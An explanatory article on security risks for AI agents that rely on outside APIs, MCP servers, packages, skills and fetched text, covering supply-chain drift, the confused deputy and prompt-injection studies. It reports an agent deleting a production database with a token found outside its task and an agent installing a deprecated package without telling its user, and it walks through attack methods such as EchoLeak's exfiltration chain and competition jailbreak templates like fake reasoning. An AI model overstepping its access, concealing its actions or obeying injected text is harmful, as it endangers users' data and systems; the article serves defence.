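# Security risks of AI agents that use external APIs, open-source components and live data

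## How does an AI agent use outside services, code and data?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, in which the model chooses actions and software carries them out. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code edit files, run commands and search the web on a developer's behalf. Other agents handle email, customer records or cloud servers. Most agents need more than the model to do this work, so they call services that other companies run, install open-source code that strangers wrote, and act on text and figures they have just fetched. Each of these gives an outsider some influence over a program that has its user's permissions.

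Even a small task can lead an ordinary coding agent to use outside services, code and data. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add currency conversion, so that a customer in Japan sees prices in yen. The agent reads the ticket that describes the feature, searches the web for a way to do it, installs ready-made code, tries out an exchange-rate service and submits the change for review.

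### What the model reads before it starts

The model only takes in and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, carries out the actions it requests and enforces any rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness does this. When the developer types one sentence, the harness puts other text before it: general instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer, and the name of the current folder. The model's context is all the text it reads at one step.

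The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function, such as a shell command. The harness runs it, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

The model never accesses a file or website directly, and a rule in the harness can block an action whatever the model outputs. Tool output stays in the context at least until the harness condenses a long conversation, so a sentence from the ticket can still influence the model when it submits the finished change.

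### The run

The ticket is in the shop's issue tracker, which the agent reaches through an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this standard. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an overview for software developers, describes such a server as a kind of API (an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another) made for language models. The server describes each of its tools in plain language, and the harness copies these descriptions into the context. Text written by the server's author therefore reaches the model before the agent has used any of the tools.

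The server fetches the ticket using the developer's login to the tracker, and the ticket's text becomes part of the context. A colleague or a member of the public may have written the ticket. For example, *Agentic AI and Security* describes a company whose help-desk requests automatically become tickets in the developers' tracker.

The MCP server is the code that runs at this step, often on the developer's own machine. Codex has a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that MCP servers must enforce their own limits. According to the official architecture page of the Model Context Protocol, a server should receive only the information it needs, without reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers, and the application that hosts the agent has to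 enforce this. That rule limits what the application sends to a server, but it does not stop a local server from opening files on the disk.

Next the agent searches the web for currency-conversion code. OpenAI provides Codex's search tool, so the search needs no new program on the developer's machine and none of the developer's logins. The search brings documentation, blog posts and forum answers into the agent's context, and anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to this material. If the agent controls the developer's everyday browser instead, it can use the developer's logins, because that browser holds cookies and open sessions for every site the developer has logged in to.

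The search finds a suitable package, which is reusable software that developers download from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). The model outputs an install command and the harness runs it. The installer fetches the package and its dependencies, the other packages it needs directly or indirectly. One command can install code by dozens of people whose names neither the agent nor the developer has seen. A package may include a script that runs during installation if the settings allow it, and the rest of its code runs when the agent tries it out. All of this code runs under the developer's account and can read any file that account can, unless a sandbox restricts it.

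The agent will probably also read the package's introductory file, the README. If it does, the package's author supplies both text in the agent's context and code on the machine. The outsiders involved at this step are that author, the maintainer of every dependency, and anyone who has stolen a maintainer's login.

Now the shop needs current rates, which a specialist company sells through its API. The company has issued the shop an access token, a digital credential that lets anyone who presents it use the service. The token's scope is the set of actions it allows, which may be only reading rates or may include changing the account's billing details. The agent writes a short test script, and the harness runs it. The script sends the token along with a request, and the answer (say, 150 yen to the dollar) enters the context. If the agent opened a settings file to find the token, the token is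 now in the context too, and a later tool call could send it elsewhere. The code that produced the rate runs on the company's machines, where the shop can't see it. The company, an intruder in its systems or whoever supplies its data could have changed the figure.

Finally, the agent submits the change to the code repository under the developer's login. To prepare the submission, it follows a skill, which is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. This skill covers how to test and describe a change. It was written by another outsider, and a colleague downloaded it from a public collection. Its text enters the agent's context, and its scripts run on the developer's machine. If a reviewer approves the change, the shop's servers will run the package and use the shop's own credentials to fetch rates for every customer, long after the agent's run has ended.

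### What the attacker controls

A threat model specifies who might attack a system, what they can reach and which parts the defender assumes are secure. Threat models for agents usually assume that the attacker controls one input, such as a ticket or a package, but not the model, the harness or the user's account. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of how attackers get into agent systems, distinguishes five kinds of attacker, each with different initial access.

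| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Where this falls in the currency-conversion run |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged outsider | Messages or links sent to the agent directly | Nowhere, unless the shop lets the public talk to the agent |
| Malicious content provider | A page, document or API reply that the agent reads | The ticket, the search results |
| Supply-chain attacker | A package, plugin or model that the system depends on | The package, its dependencies, the skill |
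| Compromised service | An outside service that the agent relies on | The exchange-rate API, the issue tracker |
| Insider or developer | Instructions, settings, stored credentials | The shop's own staff |

Insiders differ from the other attackers because they already have the access that the others are trying to gain. A supply-chain attacker who tampers with the model itself also doesn't fit the usual assumption.

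Dehghantanha lists the parts that everything else depends on: the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the operator's instructions to it, the software that executes and confines tools, the store of credentials, and the index of any private documents. The model's output is not on the list, and the survey treats the model as an untrusted generator of code. It advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Models do ignore many such instructions, but the assumption seems right for planning because an attacker can often try again and may need to succeed only once.

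### The confused deputy

Control of one input can be enough to misuse a program's permissions, a problem much older than language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user was not allowed to do, and the billing data were lost.

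Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and found none. Making the compiler refuse the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and refusing the whole directory would have blocked some users who had good reason to write there. The compiler had both its own permission and the user's, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that carries the permission to use it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler.

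A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The coding agent closely fits this description because it holds the developer's logins and the shop's token, and it reads text by ticket writers, web authors and package maintainers who have neither. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent will read so that the agent acts for the attacker.

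In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, such as the compiler, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". The model predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Codex labels each message in the context with a role, which Bolin explains indicates how much weight the content should have. This makes the model less likely to obey the wrong text but does not rule it out. David C concludes that designers should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools and APIs, and should focus on ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. Hardy's repair similarly changed the authority that came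 with each request and left the compiler's judgement alone.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also do damage without an attacker's involvement. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted on social media. A coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during routine work. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the entire API of Railway, the hosting company, including deletion.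 The call took nine seconds and also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

PocketOS later got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation that its API carried out such deletions immediately, while its dashboard delayed them by 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the existing protections are mostly built into the screens and commands that people use, whereas agents tend to work through the API and MCP. Crane also published the agent's written "confession", but this is poor evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain itself afterwards generates plausible text and has no record of its motives to check.

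The agent made this mistake without an attacker's involvement, but an attacker who steered it to the same token could have made the same call, with the same effect on the database. A token limited to domain changes would have stopped both. Ordinary use gives a fair estimate of how often an agent makes mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, because an attacker searches for inputs on which the agent fails and then sends those. An agent that errs once in ten thousand normal runs might err most of the time for a person who has found the right wording for a ticket.

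### Three channels

In the currency-conversion run, outsiders reach the agent through services, components and live data. An attacker may want to steal data, change what the agent does, or run code on the user's machine, and which of these is easy depends on the channel.

The outside services an agent uses are APIs and MCP servers. Whoever operates a service sees everything the agent sends it, so the easiest thing for a malicious operator to take is data, such as search terms, tokens and perhaps customer records. The service's replies and tool descriptions also enter the agent's context, where they can change what the agent does. A remote service can run code on the developer's machine only by exploiting a software flaw or getting the agent to run it, but a local MCP server is already running there.

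An agent uses components, which include packages, skills and the model's own weights, mainly by running code. A malicious package can read stored credentials and send them away without involving the model. A skill can do the same through its scripts, or change the agent's actions through its text. Tampered weights can change how the model responds to everything else it reads.

Live data are the tickets, web pages and exchange rates that the agent fetches while it works. They cannot run by themselves, so an attacker has to exploit whatever acts on them. Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's README contains an instruction, addressed to the AI, to download and execute a program, and an assistant with a shell tool may follow it. False data can also do harm without containing an instruction. If the exchange-rate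 feed reports 15 yen to the dollar instead of 150, the shop sells to its Japanese customers at a tenth of the price.

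## Why does approving such a system once not keep it safe?

A company can test one release of ordinary software and keep running that release. Suppose the online shop treats its coding agent the same way. In January its security team reads the code of the issue-tracker server, looks into the exchange-rate company, tries the agent on sample tickets and approves the whole system. By March that approval may be out of date, because the agent may be running newer code, installing servers that nobody reviewed, calling a service that its operator has rewritten, or combining two tools that the team examined separately.

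Most figures on how often this happens come from security vendors. Corelight sells network-security products and offers its own MCP server, OX Security sells a platform for securing AI-written code, and Glow Labs is also part of a security company. All three benefit from alarming numbers, so the denominator behind each percentage matters. Academic work has been slower. Li and Gao (2025) noted in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* that there had been little systematic study when they began analysing MCP's registries, its servers and the applications that connect to them.

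### Components change after approval

Developers often try to keep a component fixed by pinning it, which means naming one exact version in a settings file. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* describes a pin as a contract that exactly that build will run until someone deliberately changes the settings.

An MCP server's dependencies can change even when its settings name an exact release. James Lagermann of Corelight found this in his company's lab, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Nobody edited the server's settings during the five weeks he examined, yet its dependencies went through 15 different combinations. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library that handles login tokens, and the MCP software development kit (SDK), which developers use to build such servers.

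This happens because packages usually specify a dependency as a range, such as any version from 2.1 up to 3.0, so that users receive bug fixes without waiting for a new release of the package itself. The installer picks the newest version in that range on the day it runs. Suppose the shop has pinned its issue-tracker server at version 1.4.0, and the server needs a date library in that range. On Monday the installer fetches version 2.1.3 of the library. On Thursday an attacker with the maintainer's stolen login publishes 2.1.4, and the next fresh installation fetches that, even though the server is still version 1.4.0. Narrower ranges don't help much. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that the attackers it studied published patch releases, the smallest step in a version number, which even a tight range accepts.

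A lock file can close this gap by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree. One community server in Corelight's lab came with a lock file, but the coding assistants started it through uvx, a launcher that downloads and runs a Python package from one line of settings. uvx ignored the lock file and used the declared version ranges instead. Most launches reused a stored copy, but for one server that the assistant started 162 times in a week, the store held 19 builds of the same release.

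The lab finding comes from a single workstation, but the set-up that caused it seems common. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended set-up would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or build. Other servers are not pinned to a specific version. Noma Security, another vendor, points out in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) that a server set to "latest" fetches any new version each time the agent loads it. Skills change less, because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand.

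Ordinary maintenance can explain all the change Corelight measured, but a malicious release can arrive by the same route. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that an attacker published two malicious releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents on 17 November 2026. They installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could steal credentials even if nobody used the toolkit. The toolkit kept working normally. After PyPI quarantined the first release, the attacker uploaded the second.

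The agent's own software can also change in this way. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* describes malicious versions of the Claude Code extension that were available in the Cursor editor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and may have affected up to 5,000 users.

Teams also replace the model, usually on purpose. Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many companies' models, estimated in November 2026 that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. If the shop's team tested how its agent responds to hostile tickets, the results apply to the model it tested. Even for that model they are no guarantee, since testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs.

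### The agent chooses components as it works

Corelight's servers were listed in a settings file, where a reviewer could find them, but an agent can also install a server that nobody listed. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports a study in which Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions. In one example, a developer asked an agent to "set up a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent picked an old Anthropic example server from a repository marked as receiving no more security updates.

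Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, one that its owner no longer supports. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the old name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Because the sample included only these sessions, the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose a deprecated server. The pattern appeared in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

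Glow Labs also counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, so the packages are still widely used. The count doesn't separate downloads by agents from those by other automated systems and people following old tutorials.

The old servers contain four high-severity flaws. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Text on a page can induce the agent to start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The developer has already approved browsing, and the harness treats the call as covered by that approval. Glow Labs reported the flaw, and the maintainers replied that the project had been archived since May 2025 and that they would not fix the flaw there. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use it.

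A company's existing controls are likely to miss these servers. Monitoring software on the laptop detects a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine. Dependency checkers read the file that lists a project's dependencies, but a server started through npx, npm's counterpart to uvx, isn't listed there. Telling the agent to look a package up first may not be enough either. In one session, the agent queried npm, got a message that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user.

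Several fixes are possible, but each depends on someone outside the shop. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow suggests that harness makers refuse deprecated servers, but notes that this would protect only those harnesses' users. Model makers could retrain their models on current names, which he considers too expensive to be likely. The package owners could repair the old code, which would also protect people who keep using it.

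An agent may also pick the wrong tool among those already installed. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) gives the example of a malicious tool called "report" that the agent's registry selects over the legitimate "report_finance", sending the company's queries to the wrong place. Models also sometimes invent package names, which attackers can then register.

### Nobody outside can inspect a remote service

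The shop's team can read the code of a package or a local server if it has the time, but a remote MCP server runs on its operator's machines. That server may run code entirely different from the code in its public repository, as OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, writes in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The operator can replace the code at any time without announcing a new version, so the customer cannot pin a version.

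Between July and October 2026, OX studied 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. It looked for suspicious ones, including those that hide instructions to the model in a tool's description, known as tool poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine reports the results, but only for flagged MCP servers does it give the total that the figures are out of.

| What OX found | Share | Share of what |
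|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and tool poisoning | 22% | MCP servers that OX flagged |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | MCP servers that OX flagged |
| Prompt injection and tool poisoning | 26% | Skills, presumably those OX flagged |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 0% | Skills, presumably those OX flagged |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Skills, presumably those OX flagged |
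| A source owner that OX could find | 70% | MCP servers, either all or only flagged ones |
| A source owner that OX could find | 93% | npm packages, either all or only flagged ones |
| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | MCP servers, either all or only flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | MCP servers, presumably those OX judged malicious |

The figures for flagged components describe how suspicious servers and skills work. They don't show how common such components are, which would require the share of examined components that were flagged in each group. The 67% figure matters most for inspection because outsiders could not verify the deployed code of those servers.

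OX found that 82% of malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. This complicates the case against one-time approval, because a careful first review could have caught some of them and an alarm that responds only to changes would miss them. However, the first version OX observed may not be the first one published, so some of these servers may have started out harmless and turned malicious before OX began watching.

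A service can also change hands. In a separate study of 15,465 public MCP servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames, OX found that 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from every agent still set to call the old server, without any change to the customers' own settings.

Even an unchanged server can use an old approval for a new purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes OX's test of Claude Code with an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of stored passwords and keys, and received it without further approval from the user. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of "always allow", and that the model's ability to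 notice malicious content was not a security boundary. A newer model might have refused, but Claude Code would still not have asked the user.

### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose the shop's owner gives an assistant agent two tools, one that reads her mail but cannot send any, and one that requests a web address and returns the page. A reviewer who looks at the mail reader alone can correctly conclude that a hostile message might confuse the agent, but that the tool gives it no way to send anything to the attacker. The same reviewer can rightly judge that the web tool is safe by itself because it handles public pages and has no access to private data, and approve it too.

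Now the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, and the agent has both tools:

1. The agent reads the inbox. One message, from an attacker, instructs it to find the latest password-reset code and open a certain web address with the code added to the end.
2. The agent finds the code in another message. Its context now holds the attacker's instruction and the owner's secret.
3. The agent requests the address. The attacker's web server records every address that anyone requests from it, so the attacker now has the code.

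The leak needs three things in one agent: text from outsiders, access to private data and a way to send data out. The mail reader supplied the first two and the web tool supplied the third, although neither tool has a bug and the web tool only "reads". A model may well not act on the message, but if it does, nothing in the arrangement of tools prevents the leak.

Reviewing every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Noma says a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. A reviewer can do better by labelling each tool with the three properties and checking whether any one agent has all of them. Noma's analysis of several hundred popular MCP servers and skills suggests that many agents would fail this check. Help Net Security reports that half of the MCP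 servers that could communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data in the same set of tools.

TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports that by using two of Anthropic's own servers together, one for the Git version-control system and one for files, researchers at the security company Cyata could run code of their choice on the machine. Cyata argued that each server might look safe in isolation. However, the Git server had three bugs, which Anthropic fixed in December 2025, so a perfect review of that server alone would have stopped this attack, though not the leak from the owner's mailbox.

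### What the usual checks establish

Software companies had trouble with other people's code long before agents existed, and they have developed several ways to track it. These methods all examine one component or one build at a time, so none would flag the combination of the mail reader and the web tool.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, with their versions. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, the company can search its lists to find which products contain that library. A list doesn't establish that a component is safe, and it describes only one build, so Corelight's server would have needed 15 lists in five weeks. Existing lists won't include a server that the agent installs next month, and they may give only the name of a remote service.

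A hash-pinned lock file records each package's version and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the package file's contents. If the registry supplies a file with a different hash, the installation fails, even if the version number matches. *The PyPI Attack That Missed Me*, a blog post by an AI agent about its own software, describes an attack in which malicious releases 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of the LiteLLM package were published. The agent's lock file specified 1.80.0, so its installer never fetched them. A lock file establishes only that the code hasn't changed since the lock file was written, so it also preserves any code that was already malicious.

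Similarly, pinning a server to a commit, a recorded revision of the source code, keeps the server's own code from changing. Docker pins each local server in its MCP registry to one commit, because a label such as "latest" can refer to different code over time. Corelight's finding shows why this is not enough if a launcher then fetches the dependencies afresh.

A pin works only if software enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini. An attacker could use it to swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one, and the agent would install the malicious plugin despite the pinned hash. AIR, which sells scanners for agent add-ons, says that no marketplace could fix this and that users had to update the agent itself.

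Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed statement of which repository and build process produced a package. If the installer checks it, it can expose a package that an attacker built on their own computer and uploaded with a stolen login. But if the attacker has changed the source code or taken over the build process, the malicious package will have a valid signature.

npm made such statements generally available in October 2023, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, which argues that the world of AI agents has none of the controls that npm built up over the years. That is too sweeping, since many MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages and can use the same controls. It is a fairer description of skills that people copy from public collections.

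Scanners compare a list of packages with a database of known flaws, and some also look for suspicious code. A clean result means that the scanner found nothing it can recognise. The flaws that Glow Labs found had no entries in the standard public catalogue, so a scanner that relies on it would have missed them. Scanners can also recommend the wrong fix. Aident's *MCP SDK npm Audit Wants a Downgrade* describes an alert for which npm's tool recommends an older version of the SDK. Downgrading can break a working server, and a newer version has the fix.

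A customer can at least check the text that a remote server sends. A small open-source program called mcpseal stores a hash of every tool's definition and blocks any tool whose definition changes. This would catch an operator who rewrites a description to mislead the model, but not one who changes what the tool does with the data and leaves the description alone.

### Frozen code ages

Customers can freeze code that they run themselves. Corelight pinned five servers to exact commits, installed each once from a hash-pinned lock file, started them directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times in total, and each server's installed packages still matched the list from installation day.

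Freezing a server's package versions also stops security fixes from arriving. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some were security-sensitive. Versions 1.25 to 1.29 of the MCP SDK can bring in a web component with a known flaw. The fix came in 1.30.0, so a server frozen at 1.27 stays exposed until someone updates its lock file. The protocol's rules for proving who is calling also change, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

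A team therefore has to choose when to accept changes, and accepting them early or late carries risk. If it refuses any release less than a week old, it avoids attacks like the 11-hour one on the Claude Code extension, but leaves newly disclosed flaws open for a week. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, recommends installing from an internal mirror, a private copy of the registry that holds only approved versions, but someone still has to approve them. This can take daily work. Lagermann, for example, has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected one the next morning.

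The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes some of this upkeep a legal duty for manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. They must exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including open-source ones, and must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to whoever maintains that component. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act also requires a software bill of materials, but this list need only cover top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer may leave out the packages those dependencies rely on.

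## How can fetched text take control of an agent, and how often does it?

A lock file can keep an agent's code from changing, but the agent reads new tickets, emails and web pages on every run, and nobody can approve those in advance. Any of them can carry an indirect prompt injection, which NIST, the US standards agency, also calls agent hijacking. It is hard to say how often these injections succeed. Published failure rates for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, range from 0.05% to 33.3% because testers use different attacks and count different things.

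### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers found a way to fix. Suppose the shop's staff can look up a customer by name, and a poorly written program pastes whatever they type into a database command. An attacker types a name, a closing quotation mark and a second command that deletes the customer table. The database receives all of this as one string and relies on punctuation to mark where the name ends, so it runs both commands. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

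Parameterised queries fix this. The program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the blank, so nothing in the name can change that structure. If the attacker types the same text again, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds nobody.

A language model has no equivalent step. It predicts each token from the whole context, including the labels that show who wrote each part. Because those labels are also text, an attacker can write something that looks like one.

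A blanket rule against following fetched text wouldn't work either. The developer in the currency-conversion example asked the agent to carry out a ticket, which consists of instructions. The agent should follow an instruction to round prices to the nearest yen, but refuse one to send the settings file to an outside address. Both are in the same document, and the agent has to infer which the developer would want.

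Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits Greshake and his team with the term. Earlier work had mostly dealt with direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model directly. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches text from outside, an attacker without access to the application can still attack it by publishing or sending something it will later retrieve.

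### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked data

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, documents and chats. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and described it publicly in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak as a case of data theft with no user interaction. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question at some point.

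The attack began with an email. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch messages containing instructions for Copilot. Aim worded its email as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier didn't catch it.

Later the employee asked Copilot a question, perhaps about the company's holiday rules. Copilot searched the mailbox and files for relevant passages and added them to the context. Aim had written the email to cover many topics so that the search was likely to select it. The attacker's text was now in the same context as the company's private material.

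The email contained instructions for the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and include it in the web address of an image in the answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer sent a request containing the data. The page could load images only from approved sites, but these included some of Microsoft's own services that would fetch an outside address on request. Aim sent the request through one of these services, and the data reached Aim's server.

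Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no affected customers. The leak was possible only because the classifier, the model, the link filter and the list of approved sites all failed. A better link filter or a shorter list would have stopped it even if the model had followed the email's instructions.

### The Gray Swan competition

EchoLeak shows that injection can work against a widely used product, but a single case gives no success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) measured the success rate through a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios.

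Each scenario was a conversation in which an agent was already working on a task, and the participant filled in a blank in the content the agent had fetched. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the blank was in a marketing message. The participant had to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other scenarios involved coding agents, which read code and comments from a repository, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

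An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid the attack from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. Concealment matters because most users read the final answer and few read through a long log of tool calls.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or about 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. The attempts include every trial run, even those that participants saw fail and never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.

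In the final results, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, although only one attempt in 200 worked. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An operator whose agent does one fixed job wants to know whether anybody can find an attack on that job, which the success rate per attempt doesn't measure.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on "single-turn agent vulnerability". Their attackers saw the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant would first have to find out which tools it has and perhaps the identifier of the email they want it to hide.

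The bound is looser than the term suggests, partly because it covers only concealed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those attacks also passed the judge of the final answer. For Opus 4.5 the proportion was about a quarter, so its rate of harmful actions was about four times its 0.5% rate for concealed attacks. Attacks that the user notices can still do harm, for example if the agent has already sent off a password. A more skilled attacker could also do better than the participants did, as OpenAI later showed with an automated one.

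The "single-turn" limit also matters, because the attacker got one piece of text in front of the agent and could not respond to what the agent did next. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests in which the networking company Cisco let attackers hold a whole conversation with each model. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% for single prompts to 73%, while that of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell to about 8%. Cisco's attackers were users talking to the model, so the figures don't carry over to fetched text. They do show that a single-turn score is a poor guide to a longer exchange, and an agent that calls the same hostile service ten times also gives the attacker a longer exchange.

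### Attacks that work on many models

Attackers can reuse some attacks across models. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models in the competition and two others. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

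Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. The most successful template presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the model treats the attacker's text as a privileged command. With small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant contributed all 63 attacks built on it.

The most effective technique across all attempts was to insert fake reasoning, written as though the model had already thought the matter through and decided to act. It succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 uses. Most of the models ran with their own reasoning switched off, so this result may not hold for models that reason before they act. In one comparison, the same attacks worked 30% of the time on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons and 35% on the version that doesn't.

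More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions. They found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The model's family, and presumably how its developer trained it, made more difference than its capability.

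### What repeated attempts add

Most attackers can try more than once, so their overall chance of success is higher than the success rate per attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1−p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the developer's report on the model's tests) gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, which can be used to check the formula.

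| Attempts | Success predicted if attempts were independent | Success measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attempts were clearly not independent, probably in part because some targets are much harder than others. If every attack succeeded against 4.7% of targets and none succeeded against the rest, the success rate would still be 4.7% after 100 attempts. If all targets were equally weak and the attempts were independent, it would be 99%. The measured rate was 63%, so many targets fell after repeated attempts, while 37% withstood all 100. Attacks also resemble one another, so repeatedly rewording a failed one adds little.

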